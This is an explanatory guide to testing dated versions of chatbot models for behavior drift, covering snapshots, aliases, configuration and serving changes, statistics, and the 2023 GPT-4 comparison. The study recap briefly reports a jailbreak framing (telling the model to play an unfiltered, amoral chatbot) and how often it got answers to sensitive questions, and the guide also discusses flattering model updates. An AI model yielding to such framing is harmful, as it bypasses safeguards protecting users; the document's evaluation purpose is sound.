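# Comparing dated versions of a chatbot model to find when its behavior changed

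## What a dated model version holds fixed

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a service built around a large language model, a program that continues text using billions of numbers (its weights) that the company set in training. Companies revise these services often, and not always openly. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not announced one update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A daily user may find a chatbot curter, more flattering, or worse at code than it was last month, but it is hard to tell when the change came or what the company altered to cause it, because users see very little besides the answers.

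Chatbot companies also sell software developers access to their models. Some of these models have a version name, usually with a date in it, that the company says will always lead to the same model. For instance, gpt-4-0613 is the version of GPT-4 from June 13, 2023. Anyone with an account can put the same questions to two such versions and compare the answers, as three researchers did in 2023 with GPT-4's March and June versions. The version name holds fixed much less than the whole chatbot, which limits what can be learned from the comparison.

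### The path of a message

Suppose a user pastes a cover letter into a chatbot and asks for an opinion. Before the model receives the letter, the product adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company. In the Claude apps, these instructions supply current facts about Anthropic's products and encourage behaviors such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic revises them periodically and, according to its *System prompts*, publishes one version for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The product may also add material from memory. ChatGPT can draw on saved memories and past chats, according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization*, so the model may receive different text from two people who paste the same letter.

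The product then selects a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced automatic routing, which, as 9to5Mac described it, let ChatGPT answer quickly or reason at more length depending on the request. The model also depends on the user's subscription, so two people comparing their experiences of ChatGPT may well be using different models. Under the arrangement that OpenAI announced on October 7, 2026, in its *ChatGPT release notes*, the chat tab uses GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users, while the "Pro" reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra.

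Several Claude models also come with safety classifiers, automatic checks that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that they can usually still get an answer by sending the request to another Claude model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's own apps make this switch by default when a classifier flags a message, though users can turn it off.

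The model then uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), based on all the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This is called sampling, and the provider can tune it. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens, and the top-p setting excludes unlikely ones. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it typically keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. Because the draw is random, the same model can give two different verdicts on the same cover letter within a minute.

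Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each kind of chip needs its own optimizations.

### Retraining, configuration and serving

A provider can change the answer at any point on this path through retraining, configuration or a serving change. *Retraining* is any further training that changes the weights. *Configuration* is what the provider sets around unchanged weights: system prompt, memory, tools, routing between models, filters, sampling settings, and how long the model reasons before answering. A *serving change* is a change in the hardware, software or numerical precision used to run the model.

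Developers routinely retrain chatbot models after release. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and each involved new training.

Configuration changes alone can make an assistant noticeably worse. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its quality had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes, none of which altered the model's weights. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug caused the feature to keep clearing reasoning at every turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited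 final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company later measured a 3% drop from that line on one of its evaluations.

Changes to how a model is served are harder to see, partly because nobody intends their effects. In August 2025 Anthropic mistakenly began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. That same month, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and an update to the sampling code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable token. Anthropic found that this last bug could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next.

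One incident can involve more than one kind of change. When OpenAI decided that its GPT-4o update of April 2025 had made ChatGPT too flattering, it edited the system prompt on a Sunday night and began restoring the earlier model the next day. Outsiders cannot always tell which kind of change was made. In its developer *Changelog*, OpenAI reported on February 3, 2026 that it had made two models about 40% faster without changing their weights. In the entry for September 25, it reported a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but did not say whether it had corrected the weights or other software. It kept the model names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

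### Capability and behavior

Retraining a chatbot between versions usually means repeating only the later part of its training. The earlier part, pre-training, teaches the model to predict text. It is expensive, takes months for the largest models, and produces a model that can continue a document but does not converse. Post-training turns this model into an assistant. OpenAI describes this as two steps. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a collection of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals concern correctness, others safety or whether users like the answer, and the company chooses how much each counts.

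*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay written in response to the 2023 comparison, distinguishes a model's capabilities, which are what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behavior, which is what it does with the prompt it is given. It argues that capabilities come from pre-training, which companies do not repeat for a given model. Fine-tuning (post-training, in the terms used here) costs little, is done regularly, and can either draw a capability out or suppress it. On this argument, capabilities should stay largely the same from version to version while behavior changes, sometimes drastically.

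Behavior may also change in ways nobody intended. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, who worked on the GPT-4 comparison, likened fine-tuning to gene editing because a change made for one purpose can have side effects elsewhere.

The rule that capability stays the same is only a tendency, and probably a weaker one now than in 2023. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers should make a model better at the tasks it practices. A company can also put a different model behind the same product name, and the new model may lack some of the old one's capabilities. The distinction between capability and behavior still matters when interpreting a test, because every test records behavior. The word limit in Claude Code lowered a score without reducing the model's capability, but a tester who saw only the score could easily have concluded that the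 model had lost some of its skill. To show that a model can no longer do something, a tester has to try other prompts and settings and find that the model fails with those too.

### Snapshots and aliases

Developers reach a model through the provider's application programming interface, or API. A program sends a request containing a model name, the text and any settings the developer chooses, and receives the answer. Unlike the consumer product, the API lets the developer write the system prompt and includes no memory of earlier chats unless the developer supplies it. Anthropic states that its updates to the system prompt of the Claude apps do not apply to the API.

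The model name in the request may be a *snapshot*, a version that the provider names by date and says it will not change. Or it may be an *alias*, a name without a fixed version, which the provider can point to a new model at any time. Calling a snapshot by its dated name instead of an alias is known as *pinning*. On January 13, 2026, for example, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini, for a small voice model, to a snapshot dated December 15, 2025. Programs that used the alias got a new model that day. Those that had pinned gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 kept the old one. The alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT itself, and OpenAI announced updates to it on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. (Its notices speak of the "chat-latest snapshot", which in the sense used here is a contradiction.)

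You can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with that generation. Providers also differ in how much they promise. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

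Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights or configuration of an existing version. It also lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic as infrastructure that can change over time, with minor effects on the answers. Several of these belong to configuration as defined above, so the snapshot reliably fixes only the weights, and only until the provider withdraws the version.

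### What a comparison allows one to infer

A chatbot gives answer y to message x with probability P(y | x, W, C, S), where W is the weights, C the configuration and S the serving. A user who compares this month's ChatGPT with last month's is comparing P(y | x, W₁, C₁, S₁) with P(y | x, W₂, C₂, S₂), and any of the three may have changed. A tester who sends identical requests to two dated versions on the same afternoon compares P(y | x, W₁, C, S) with P(y | x, W₂, C, S). If the answers differ by more than chance, the only remaining explanation is the weights. The tester can then conclude that the provider made the change after it froze the older version and before it froze the newer one, even if nobody was testing at the time.

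This reasoning depends on each name still leading to its original weights, and on C and S being the same on both sides. The second assumption can easily fail. GPT-5 reasoned at a medium setting by default and GPT-5.1 did not reason by default, so the same request runs under different configurations if it leaves the setting out. The tester cannot equalize some settings, such as temperature on GPT-6 Astra, which does not accept a custom value. Filters may also differ, because only some Claude models have the classifiers described above, and a rise in refusals from one snapshot to the next could come from a classifier rather than the weights. Serving faults can also affect results. A test of Sonnet 4 during the bad hour on August 31, 2025 would have recorded misbehavior unrelated to the model's training.

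The date in a version's name also doesn't show when users first encountered the change. The voice model dated December 15 reached users of the alias four weeks later. OpenAI often combines many small adjustments to the training process into a single update, so a comparison can show that the model was retrained but not which adjustment changed its behavior. Outsiders can mostly only speculate about which one did.

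If the snapshots behave the same but the product seems to have changed, the cause may be the product's configuration or a model that the company never offered as a snapshot. Claude Code in the spring of 2026 is a clear example of a configuration problem. Anthropic confirmed that the API was unaffected, so comparing snapshots would have missed all three causes. *Feature Request*, a post by developers on OpenAI's forum, addressed the problem of a missing snapshot. It asked for a dated version of the GPT-5 model used in ChatGPT, and accepted that any built-in instructions could stay secret as long as the model's behavior did not change after results were published. If a model is available only through an alias, users lose access to the old version as soon as the provider assigns the alias to another model.

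Agreement between snapshots is weaker evidence than a difference, because it holds only for the questions asked. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems in Claude Code, and an outsider with a few hundred questions will probably miss things too. The inference also assumes that the product did change. In 2023, skeptics favored the explanation that heavy users of ChatGPT were just noticing more of its limitations. This is plausible but should not be the default, because in both of Anthropic's incidents the early complaints were hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback, yet many turned out to be right.

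A change in how the model is served can also change its answers. If one snapshot answers the same request differently this month than last, with every setting specified, the provider's promise not to retrain it should rule out retraining. Anthropic tells its customers that the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

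## Setting up a comparison: versions, questions and repeat runs

Putting the same questions to two versions of a model costs little. At the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* developer page, 800 questions of 300 tokens each, with 500-token answers and no reasoning, cost about $13. Most of the work is choosing the versions and writing the questions, and asking more questions will not correct a mistake in either.

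### Listing the versions

The tester begins with a list, in order of date, of everything the company released or changed. OpenAI's developer changelog gives the day on which a model name appeared or moved. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) cover ChatGPT itself, so they help to date what ordinary users met. Each model also has a page listing the snapshots that developers can call. Part of a list for 2026, taken mostly from the changelog that OpenAI keeps, might look like this:

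| Date | Name | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| March 13 | gpt-5.4 | Fixed a small bug in image input; same name |
| April 24 | gpt-5.5 | Released the model; the name leads to gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 |
| May 5 | chat-latest | Introduced the alias for ChatGPT's Instant model |
| July 9 | gpt-5.6-sol | Released the model; no dated name |
| September 25 | gpt-6-sol, gpt-6-luna | Fixed an image bug; same names |
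| October 7 | chat-latest | Moved the alias to a newer model |
| November 24 | chat-latest | Moved the alias again |

The two image repairs belong on the list even though OpenAI released no new version on those days. Someone who tested gpt-5.4 on photographs in early March and again in April could get different results under the same model name and, without the March 13 entry, might well attribute the difference to retraining.

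Sources sometimes give different launch dates for the same version. Google's release notes give March 26, 2026 for gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview, a voice model, but the table in Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists March 11. The two-week gap doesn't affect which versions a tester compares, but it matters a good deal when matching a change to the day users began complaining, so it is worth recording both dates and their sources.

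A comparison that uses an alias needs an entry for each time the alias moved to a different model. OpenAI introduced chat-latest on May 5 and had posted five more notices about it by November 24, none of which describes how the model's behavior changed. OpenAI also changed the alias's definition. In June it followed the Instant model, in August the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers, and by October the latest model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. An alias can move even if its name includes a version number. OpenAI released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on March 3 and pointed it to a newer model 13 days later.

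The models behind chat-latest may never get a dated name. In June 2026, OpenAI's *chat-latest* listed only one snapshot, also called chat-latest. OpenAI recommended that developers use GPT-5.5 instead, but the two differed. GPT-5.5 had training data up to December 1, 2025 and accepted about a million tokens of text, while chat-latest had data up to August 31, 2025 and accepted 128,000. A tester who pinned GPT-5.5 to study that month's ChatGPT would probably have been studying a different model.

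For a product like this, the tester can compare behavior before and after a change only if they collected answers before it happened. The tester therefore runs the questions on the alias at regular intervals and keeps every answer. It is difficult to work out later when the alias switched snapshots. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A reply offered a useful table of aliases and their current snapshots, but it didn't include starting dates.

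An alias can also lag the newest snapshot. A developer in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* guessed that OpenAI delays the switch on purpose so that early adopters can find problems first. Anthropic's *Models overview* stated in 2025 that its aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google name versions

OpenAI dropped the date from the names of its main models in the summer of 2026. GPT-5.5, from April, has a dated snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, from July, lists the default snapshot as gpt-5.6-sol, without a date, as a participant in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* noticed at the time. The shorter name gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, gpt-6-astra.

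Scores that a company published earlier are a poor substitute for running the old version, because two scores under one model name may come from different snapshots. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI noted that it keeps working on its models, and that its figures for older ones came from recent snapshots and might differ slightly from those in previous reports.

Anthropic promises that an updated model always gets a new name, which is the firmest commitment of the three companies. Its older, dated names vary by platform. The October 2025 version of Claude Haiku 4.5 is claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 on Anthropic's API and claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google Cloud, and it has a longer name on Amazon Bedrock. All three names should lead to the same weights, but different companies may run the servers, so a tester should use the same platform for both versions being compared.

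Google sorts its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. The "latest" names are aliases, so the model behind them can change. For example, gemini-flash-latest moved to gemini-3-flash-preview on January 21, 2026 and to gemini-3.5-flash on May 19. In the Gemini API, such an alias can point to a preview or experimental model, whereas the auto-updated aliases on Google Cloud always point to the latest stable model, according to Google's *Model versions*.

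Google's stable model names can also become aliases. Google released gemini-3.7-flash as a stable model on August 13, 2026, then deprecated it on October 8 and began sending its requests to gemini-3.8-flash. Anyone who compares those two names today is comparing Gemini 3.8 Flash with itself and will wrongly find that nothing changed. Google did the same to gemini-3.5-flash, whose requests now go to gemini-3.6-flash. A list of versions therefore needs checking on the day of the test.

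Some differently named versions use the same model with different software around it. On November 24, OpenAI released gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare, which it describes as a configuration, meaning an existing model combined with software for clinical questions, including a search index of medical sources. Comparing it with gpt-6.2-astra would measure the effect of that software, and the list should include a note explaining this.

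It makes sense to question the oldest versions first, because OpenAI may retire chat variants on as little as three months' notice, or less for safety reasons, according to its *Deprecations* page.

### Writing the questions

A question set should target one behavior at a time. User complaints and the company's own documents can both suggest behaviors to test. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, and clarified, among other things, how they should handle false premises. That revision is a good reason to put questions with false premises to versions from before and after August, but it doesn't by itself show that any model changed.

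The tester should settle the scoring rule before reading any answers. Two sets of answers always differ in some way, and a rule written afterwards will tend to pick out whichever difference the tester happened to notice. To test for flattery, the tester can give the model pieces of work with a serious fault planted in each, such as a cover letter addressed to the wrong company or a budget that does not add up. An answer counts as flattering if it praises the work without mentioning the fault. This is a better rule than asking whether the answer sounds flattering, which is too loose.

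This rule is flawed because a model that overlooks the fault will also praise the work. To test behavior more than capability, the tester can ask each version separately, in neutral words, whether the document contains a mistake, and keep only the faults that both versions find.

The correct answers also need balancing. If every piece of work has a fault, a version that criticizes everything will look honest. So half the pieces should be sound, and the tester should report separately how often each version invents faults in those. Similarly, if "yes" is the right answer to nine in ten yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers "yes" scores 90%. The prime-number questions in the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions had a flaw of this kind. In multiple-choice tests, each letter should be correct equally often.

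The wording should vary from item to item. "What do you think of this?", "Is it ready to send?" and "My sister wrote this, be honest" all ask for an opinion, but post-training may have changed the response to one phrase and not the others. If every item uses the same phrasing, the tester cannot tell a general rise in flattery from a new reaction to that phrasing.

Format errors can be mistaken for wrong answers. If the tester's program expects a single letter and the newer version writes "The best choice is B, because...", a strict program will mark the answer wrong. The newer version will then appear less able when it is only wordier. It is safer to sort answers into correct, incorrect and unreadable, count refusals and answers cut off by the length limit separately, and check a few dozen unreadable answers by hand. Many models can be made to answer in a fixed form, a feature OpenAI calls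 structured outputs. This prevents most format errors, but ordinary users don't constrain the model this way, so it suits tests of knowledge better than tests of style.

### Scoring with another model

Reading 800 answers by hand takes days, so testers often use another language model to apply the scoring rule. That model's version then needs to be pinned too. A tester who scored one chatbot version in April and the other in June with gemini-flash-latest would have used two different scorers, and if the second was more lenient about flattery, the chatbot would seem to have improved. OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest, which rates text for harmful content, is also a moving name. Even a tester who chose the stable gemini-3.7-flash would have had a new scorer from October 8.

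The best protection is to save all the answers and score them in a single session, in random order and with the version names removed. If the scorer later becomes unavailable, the tester can rescore the whole collection with another one. It is also wise to mark perhaps 100 answers by hand, half from each version, and compare the results with the scorer's. A scorer that is wrong 10% of the time on both versions makes a real difference somewhat harder to detect, but it does little to create a false one. A scorer that is wrong 5% of the time on the old version and 15% on the new can create a false difference. This can happen, for instance, when the new version writes longer answers and the scorer gives longer answers higher scores.

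Testers should keep the prompts, answers and scoring instructions in their own files. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was deprecating its Evals platform, a service for running such tests, and the reusable prompts that developers could store with the company.

### Keeping the settings equal

Both versions should get the same system prompt, or none, but sending identical text may not ensure this. With GPT-6.2, released on November 17, 2026, OpenAI changed how its API handles the "instructions" field, where developers can put a system prompt. The same request may therefore reach GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol differently, and the tester has to read the migration guide to find out whether it does.

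Reasoning effort needs an explicit value, and versions don't all offer the same ones. GPT-5.5 accepts none, low, medium, high and xhigh. GPT-5.6 Sol adds max, and GPT-6 Astra has max but no longer accepts none. A comparison of all three has to use one of the four levels from low to xhigh. Even at the same level, one version may spend twice as long on reasoning as another. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 gives results as a curve over several levels of effort, and an outsider can do something similar by testing at two. If the difference in flattery appears at both, a mismatch between versions' effort levels is a less likely but still possible explanation.

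Testers used to set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely token almost every time and so removes most of the randomness from its answers. This is becoming impossible. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or top-p, and on July 21, 2026 Google deprecated both settings along with top-k, which limits the draw to a fixed number of likely tokens. GPT-6 Astra also does not return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. These would let a tester see from a single request how close the model had come to answering "no" instead of "yes". Testers must instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, which is slower but measures the model under the settings that its users get.

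Providers also sell the same model at several speeds, and both versions should run at the same one. OpenAI charges half price for GPT-6 Astra requests sent as a batch, which saves money on a large test, but OpenAI then decides when to process them, so the tester can't control their order.

The order of requests matters because the service may have a temporary fault. If all the old version's questions go out on Monday and all the new version's on Tuesday, a fault on Tuesday looks like a difference between versions. Mixing the two versions' requests in random order spreads any shared fault over both. This doesn't protect against a fault on only one model's servers, like the misrouting that hit Sonnet 4 in August 2025, but repeating the test on another day will often expose such a fault.

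### Measuring the noise floor

A model's answers vary by chance, so some will differ between two versions even if nothing has changed. To learn how many differ by chance, the tester runs each version through the full set of questions twice. The differences between two runs of the same version are the *noise floor*.

In an invented example, two versions of a chatbot each respond twice to 200 flawed pieces of work, and a tester judges whether each response is flattering. The verdicts differ between the old version's two runs on 22 pieces, and between the new version's two runs on 26. They differ between the two versions' first runs on 48. Chance alone would account for about 24 of those, or half. Without the second runs, the tester might have reported that the new version changed the verdict on 24% of the pieces.

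Two runs give only a rough estimate of the noise floor, and the time between them matters. Runs an hour apart mainly capture the randomness of sampling. If the second run comes a week later, the estimate also includes changes in how the model is served. A noise floor that is much larger after a week than after an hour suggests that the service is unsteady and that a small difference between versions may mean little.

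### Testing the difference

A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the versions behaved alike. Suppose a tester draws 200 prompts at random from a large pool for the old version and another 200 for the new. The old version gives flattering answers to 60 (30%) and the new version to 84 (42%).

If there were no real difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 144 out of 400, or 36%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance produces, is then

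√(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points. The observed gap is 12 points, so z = 12 / 4.8 = 2.5. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 1.2% of the time. By the usual convention, which accepts anything below 5% (z above 1.96), the rise is significant.

The tester can say with some confidence that flattery rose, but the size of the rise is much less certain. The estimate is 12 points, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 3 to 21 points.

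With only 50 prompts per version, the same percentages would give a z of 1.25, and the test would have missed the change. Smaller changes also need far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, the tester would need roughly 1,400 prompts for each version. A result of "no significant difference" from a few dozen questions is therefore very weak evidence that the behavior stayed the same.

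#### Using the same prompts for both versions

Most testers rightly send the same prompts to both versions. Some prompts draw flattery from any model, and using the same set removes that source of variation from the comparison. The calculation above is for two separate samples, so with shared prompts the tester should instead use a paired test, which uses only the prompts where the verdicts differ.

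In the noise-floor example, there were 48 such prompts. Say that on 36 of them only the new version was flattering, and on 12 only the old one. Another 48 prompts drew flattery from both versions and 104 from neither, so the totals are again 60 and 84. If the versions behaved alike, the 48 split verdicts should fall about evenly, 24 each way. McNemar's test, the standard method for this situation, gives

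z = (36 − 12) / √(36 + 12) = 3.5.

The percentages are the same as before, but the evidence is stronger because the versions agreed on the other 152 prompts. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in a thousand. If the versions' answers had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 94 prompts, and z would again have been near 2.5.

#### Repeating a prompt is not the same as adding one

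Sending 20 prompts ten times each gives less information than sending 200 different prompts once each, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if repeats of a prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are identical. With m repeats per prompt, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

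With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 200 answers give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The standard error grows from 4.8 to 11.3 points, and the same rise from 30% to 42% has a z of 1.1. A tester who ignored the correlation would report a clear result that the data do not support.

Repeat runs measure more precisely how a version responds to a given prompt. The tester can average the repeats into one rate per prompt and then compare those averages across prompts. Rewordings of a single question need to be averaged in the same way, because five ways of asking about one cover letter produce related answers. How far the result generalizes depends mostly on the number of different letters.

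#### Testing many behaviors at once

Testers will usually want to check more than flattery. If they test 20 independent behaviors at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.25%, which requires a z of about 3.0. The paired result of 3.5 would still pass, but the unpaired result of 2.5 would not.

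This correction is strict and can hide real but modest changes. When prompts are plentiful, a tester can instead use half of them to look for interesting behaviors and then test the one or two most promising on the other half. In either case, the report should state how many behaviors the tester examined, including the uninteresting ones, because "Version B is more flattering" means something different if it was the only hypothesis than if it was the best of 20.

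### Searching through many versions

When there are more than two versions, the tester first compares the oldest with the newest and, if they differ, looks for the version where the change happened. Programmers find the revision that broke a piece of software by repeatedly halving the interval, and the same method works on models under certain conditions.

Suppose there are eight versions in order, and the rate of flattery is 30% in version 1 and 42% in version 8. The tester tries version 4 and finds a rate close to 30%, so the change came later. Version 6 is close to 42%, so the change came with version 5 or version 6. Version 5 is close to 30%, so it came with version 6. The tester needed three further tests to search the seven gaps between versions. In general, n versions need log₂(n − 1) further tests, rounded up, so 64 versions would take six.

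The comparison only makes sense if the versions form a single line. OpenAI released the three models in its GPT-5.6 family, Sol, Terra and Luna, on the same day, so putting them in sequence would be meaningless. OpenAI says that Sol roughly corresponds to the plain-numbered models of earlier GPT-5 families, so a reasonable order is GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. This is a line of products, and some steps in it probably involve much more than post-training. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has newer training data than GPT-5.5.

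A wrong verdict early on sends the search into the wrong half of the versions, and later steps don't correct it. It is better to ask which end of the range version 4 is closer to than whether it differs significantly from version 1. With 200 separate prompts per version and a true 12-point change, asking which end is closer puts version 4 on the wrong side only about 4% of the time, if the rates at the two ends are accurate. The significance test would miss the change about three times in ten. Once the search has narrowed to two neighboring versions, the tester should compare them directly on new prompts.

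Halving also works only if the behavior changed once and stayed changed. A behavior that appeared in version 3 and was gone by version 6 leaves no difference between versions 1 and 8, so comparing those two gives no reason to search. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, was temporary in this way. If flattery rose, fell and rose again, halving will find one of the rises and miss the other. If it rose by just under two points with each version, the search will still identify a single version as the source of the change.

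With only eight versions, halving hardly seems worth these risks. It tests five versions instead of eight, which saves about $20 at the prices above, with 200 prompts and two runs per version. It is worth considering when there are dozens of versions or when each answer is expensive, for instance because experts have to grade it. Otherwise the tester should run every version on the same prompts and plot the rates in date order. A lasting change then appears as a step, a temporary one as a bump and a gradual one as a slope. If the change is gradual, there may be no significant difference between any two neighboring versions, so the tester needs to test for a trend across all eight.

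## The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions and what followed it

By the summer of 2023, many heavy users of ChatGPT believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied degrading the model to save on computing costs, and outsiders had little evidence besides anecdotes. That July, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). They compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and found large differences on most of the tasks they tried.

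The authors did not claim that the paper proved GPT-4 was declining, although many readers took it as proof. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. The authors substantially revised the paper after critics found a flaw in its most quoted result, and increased the number of tasks from four to eight.

### Eight tasks and two snapshots

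Chen and colleagues sent each question through the API as a user message, with the default system prompt and the temperature set to 0.1 to reduce randomness. Each task had a main score, such as the share of correct answers. They also recorded answer length and *mismatch*, the share of questions on which the two versions gave different final answers.

GPT-4's main scores on seven of the tasks were:

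| Task and score | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 numbers, correctly called prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 500 counts of "happy numbers", correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| 100 sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,506 opinion questions, answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Multi-hop questions, exact match with the right answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| 50 programming problems, answer runs as given and passes | 52.0% | 10.0% |
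| US medical licensing questions, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The remaining task used 467 visual puzzles, written out as grids of numbers. Both models improved by about two percentage points but still failed most of the puzzles. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many answers changed. According to its text, both versions gave identical output on more than 90% of the puzzles, but according to a figure caption, more than 60% of the outputs changed.

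GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4, so OpenAI's changes that spring didn't simply make both models worse. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime numbers and from 30.6% to 48.2% on the happy numbers, but fell by almost nine points on the multi-hop questions.

Some of the scores are easy to overinterpret. A multi-hop question needs facts from several sources, and the researchers had GPT-4 look for them in Wikipedia using LangChain, a software framework that requires the model to reply in a fixed format. In the example that Chen and colleagues give, the March version found the right answer (two politicians were both Democrats) but did not follow the format, so the software returned an error. The rise in the multi-hop score from 1.2% to 37.8% is therefore probably due in large part to formatting, and does not show a matching increase in GPT-4's knowledge.

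The mismatch figure is useful because a small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points from March to June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some earlier mistakes and made new ones, so a hospital that had checked the March version question by question could not have relied on those checks in June.

The June version of GPT-4 refused the sensitive questions more often than the March version did. The average answer shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, because the June version tended to give a one-line apology instead of a paragraph of reasons. The researchers also wrapped the questions in a popular "jailbreak", a prompt telling the model to play an unfiltered and amoral chatbot. With this prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, whereas GPT-3.5 still answered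 96% in June.

With only 100 sensitive questions, small changes are hard to interpret. The unpaired test described earlier gives a z of about 3.4 for GPT-4's fall from 21 direct answers to 5, which is clear evidence of a change. GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 gives a z of 1.95, just below the usual threshold of 1.96.

#### The noise floor for opinions

The opinion questions were multiple-choice questions from public polls. GPT-4 mostly stopped answering them between the March and June versions. When asked about America's future importance in the world, the March version picked an option, while the June version replied that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

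GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question, but 27% of its choices changed between March and June. To measure how much of this was chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. Chance would therefore account for roughly 5 of the 27 points, and the other 22 or so reflect a real difference between the versions.

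These repeat runs provide some of the most useful numbers in the paper, and few later studies include comparable runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) described them as the closest published counterpart to its own test of a model against itself. It also noted that neither the 2023 paper nor several later studies stated the smallest change they could detect. The 2023 paper gives no repeat rates for its other tasks, but at a temperature of 0.1, chance seems very unlikely to explain a 33-point change in a score on 1,000 questions.

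### The dispute over prime numbers

The first draft reported a test of the models on 500 numbers, with questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" and an instruction to think step by step before answering yes or no. According to Scientific American, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. This apparent collapse became the result that people quoted.

All 500 numbers were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime and the June version almost always called it composite, which explains both scores. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way, so its apparent improvement didn't reflect better ability either. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task.

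They also doubted that the March version did any checking. For 19997, it listed all the primes that might divide the number and then stated that none did, without doing any division. Kapoor later suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI might have fine-tuned GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites after March, which would have changed its default answer.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their 500 primes and cited the critique. On this balanced set, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The June version of GPT-4 scored 51.1%, which agrees with the critics. It called the number composite in 49.9% + 48.8% of all cases, counting first the composites and then the primes. (The paper adds these up to 99.7%, but the sum is 98.7%.)

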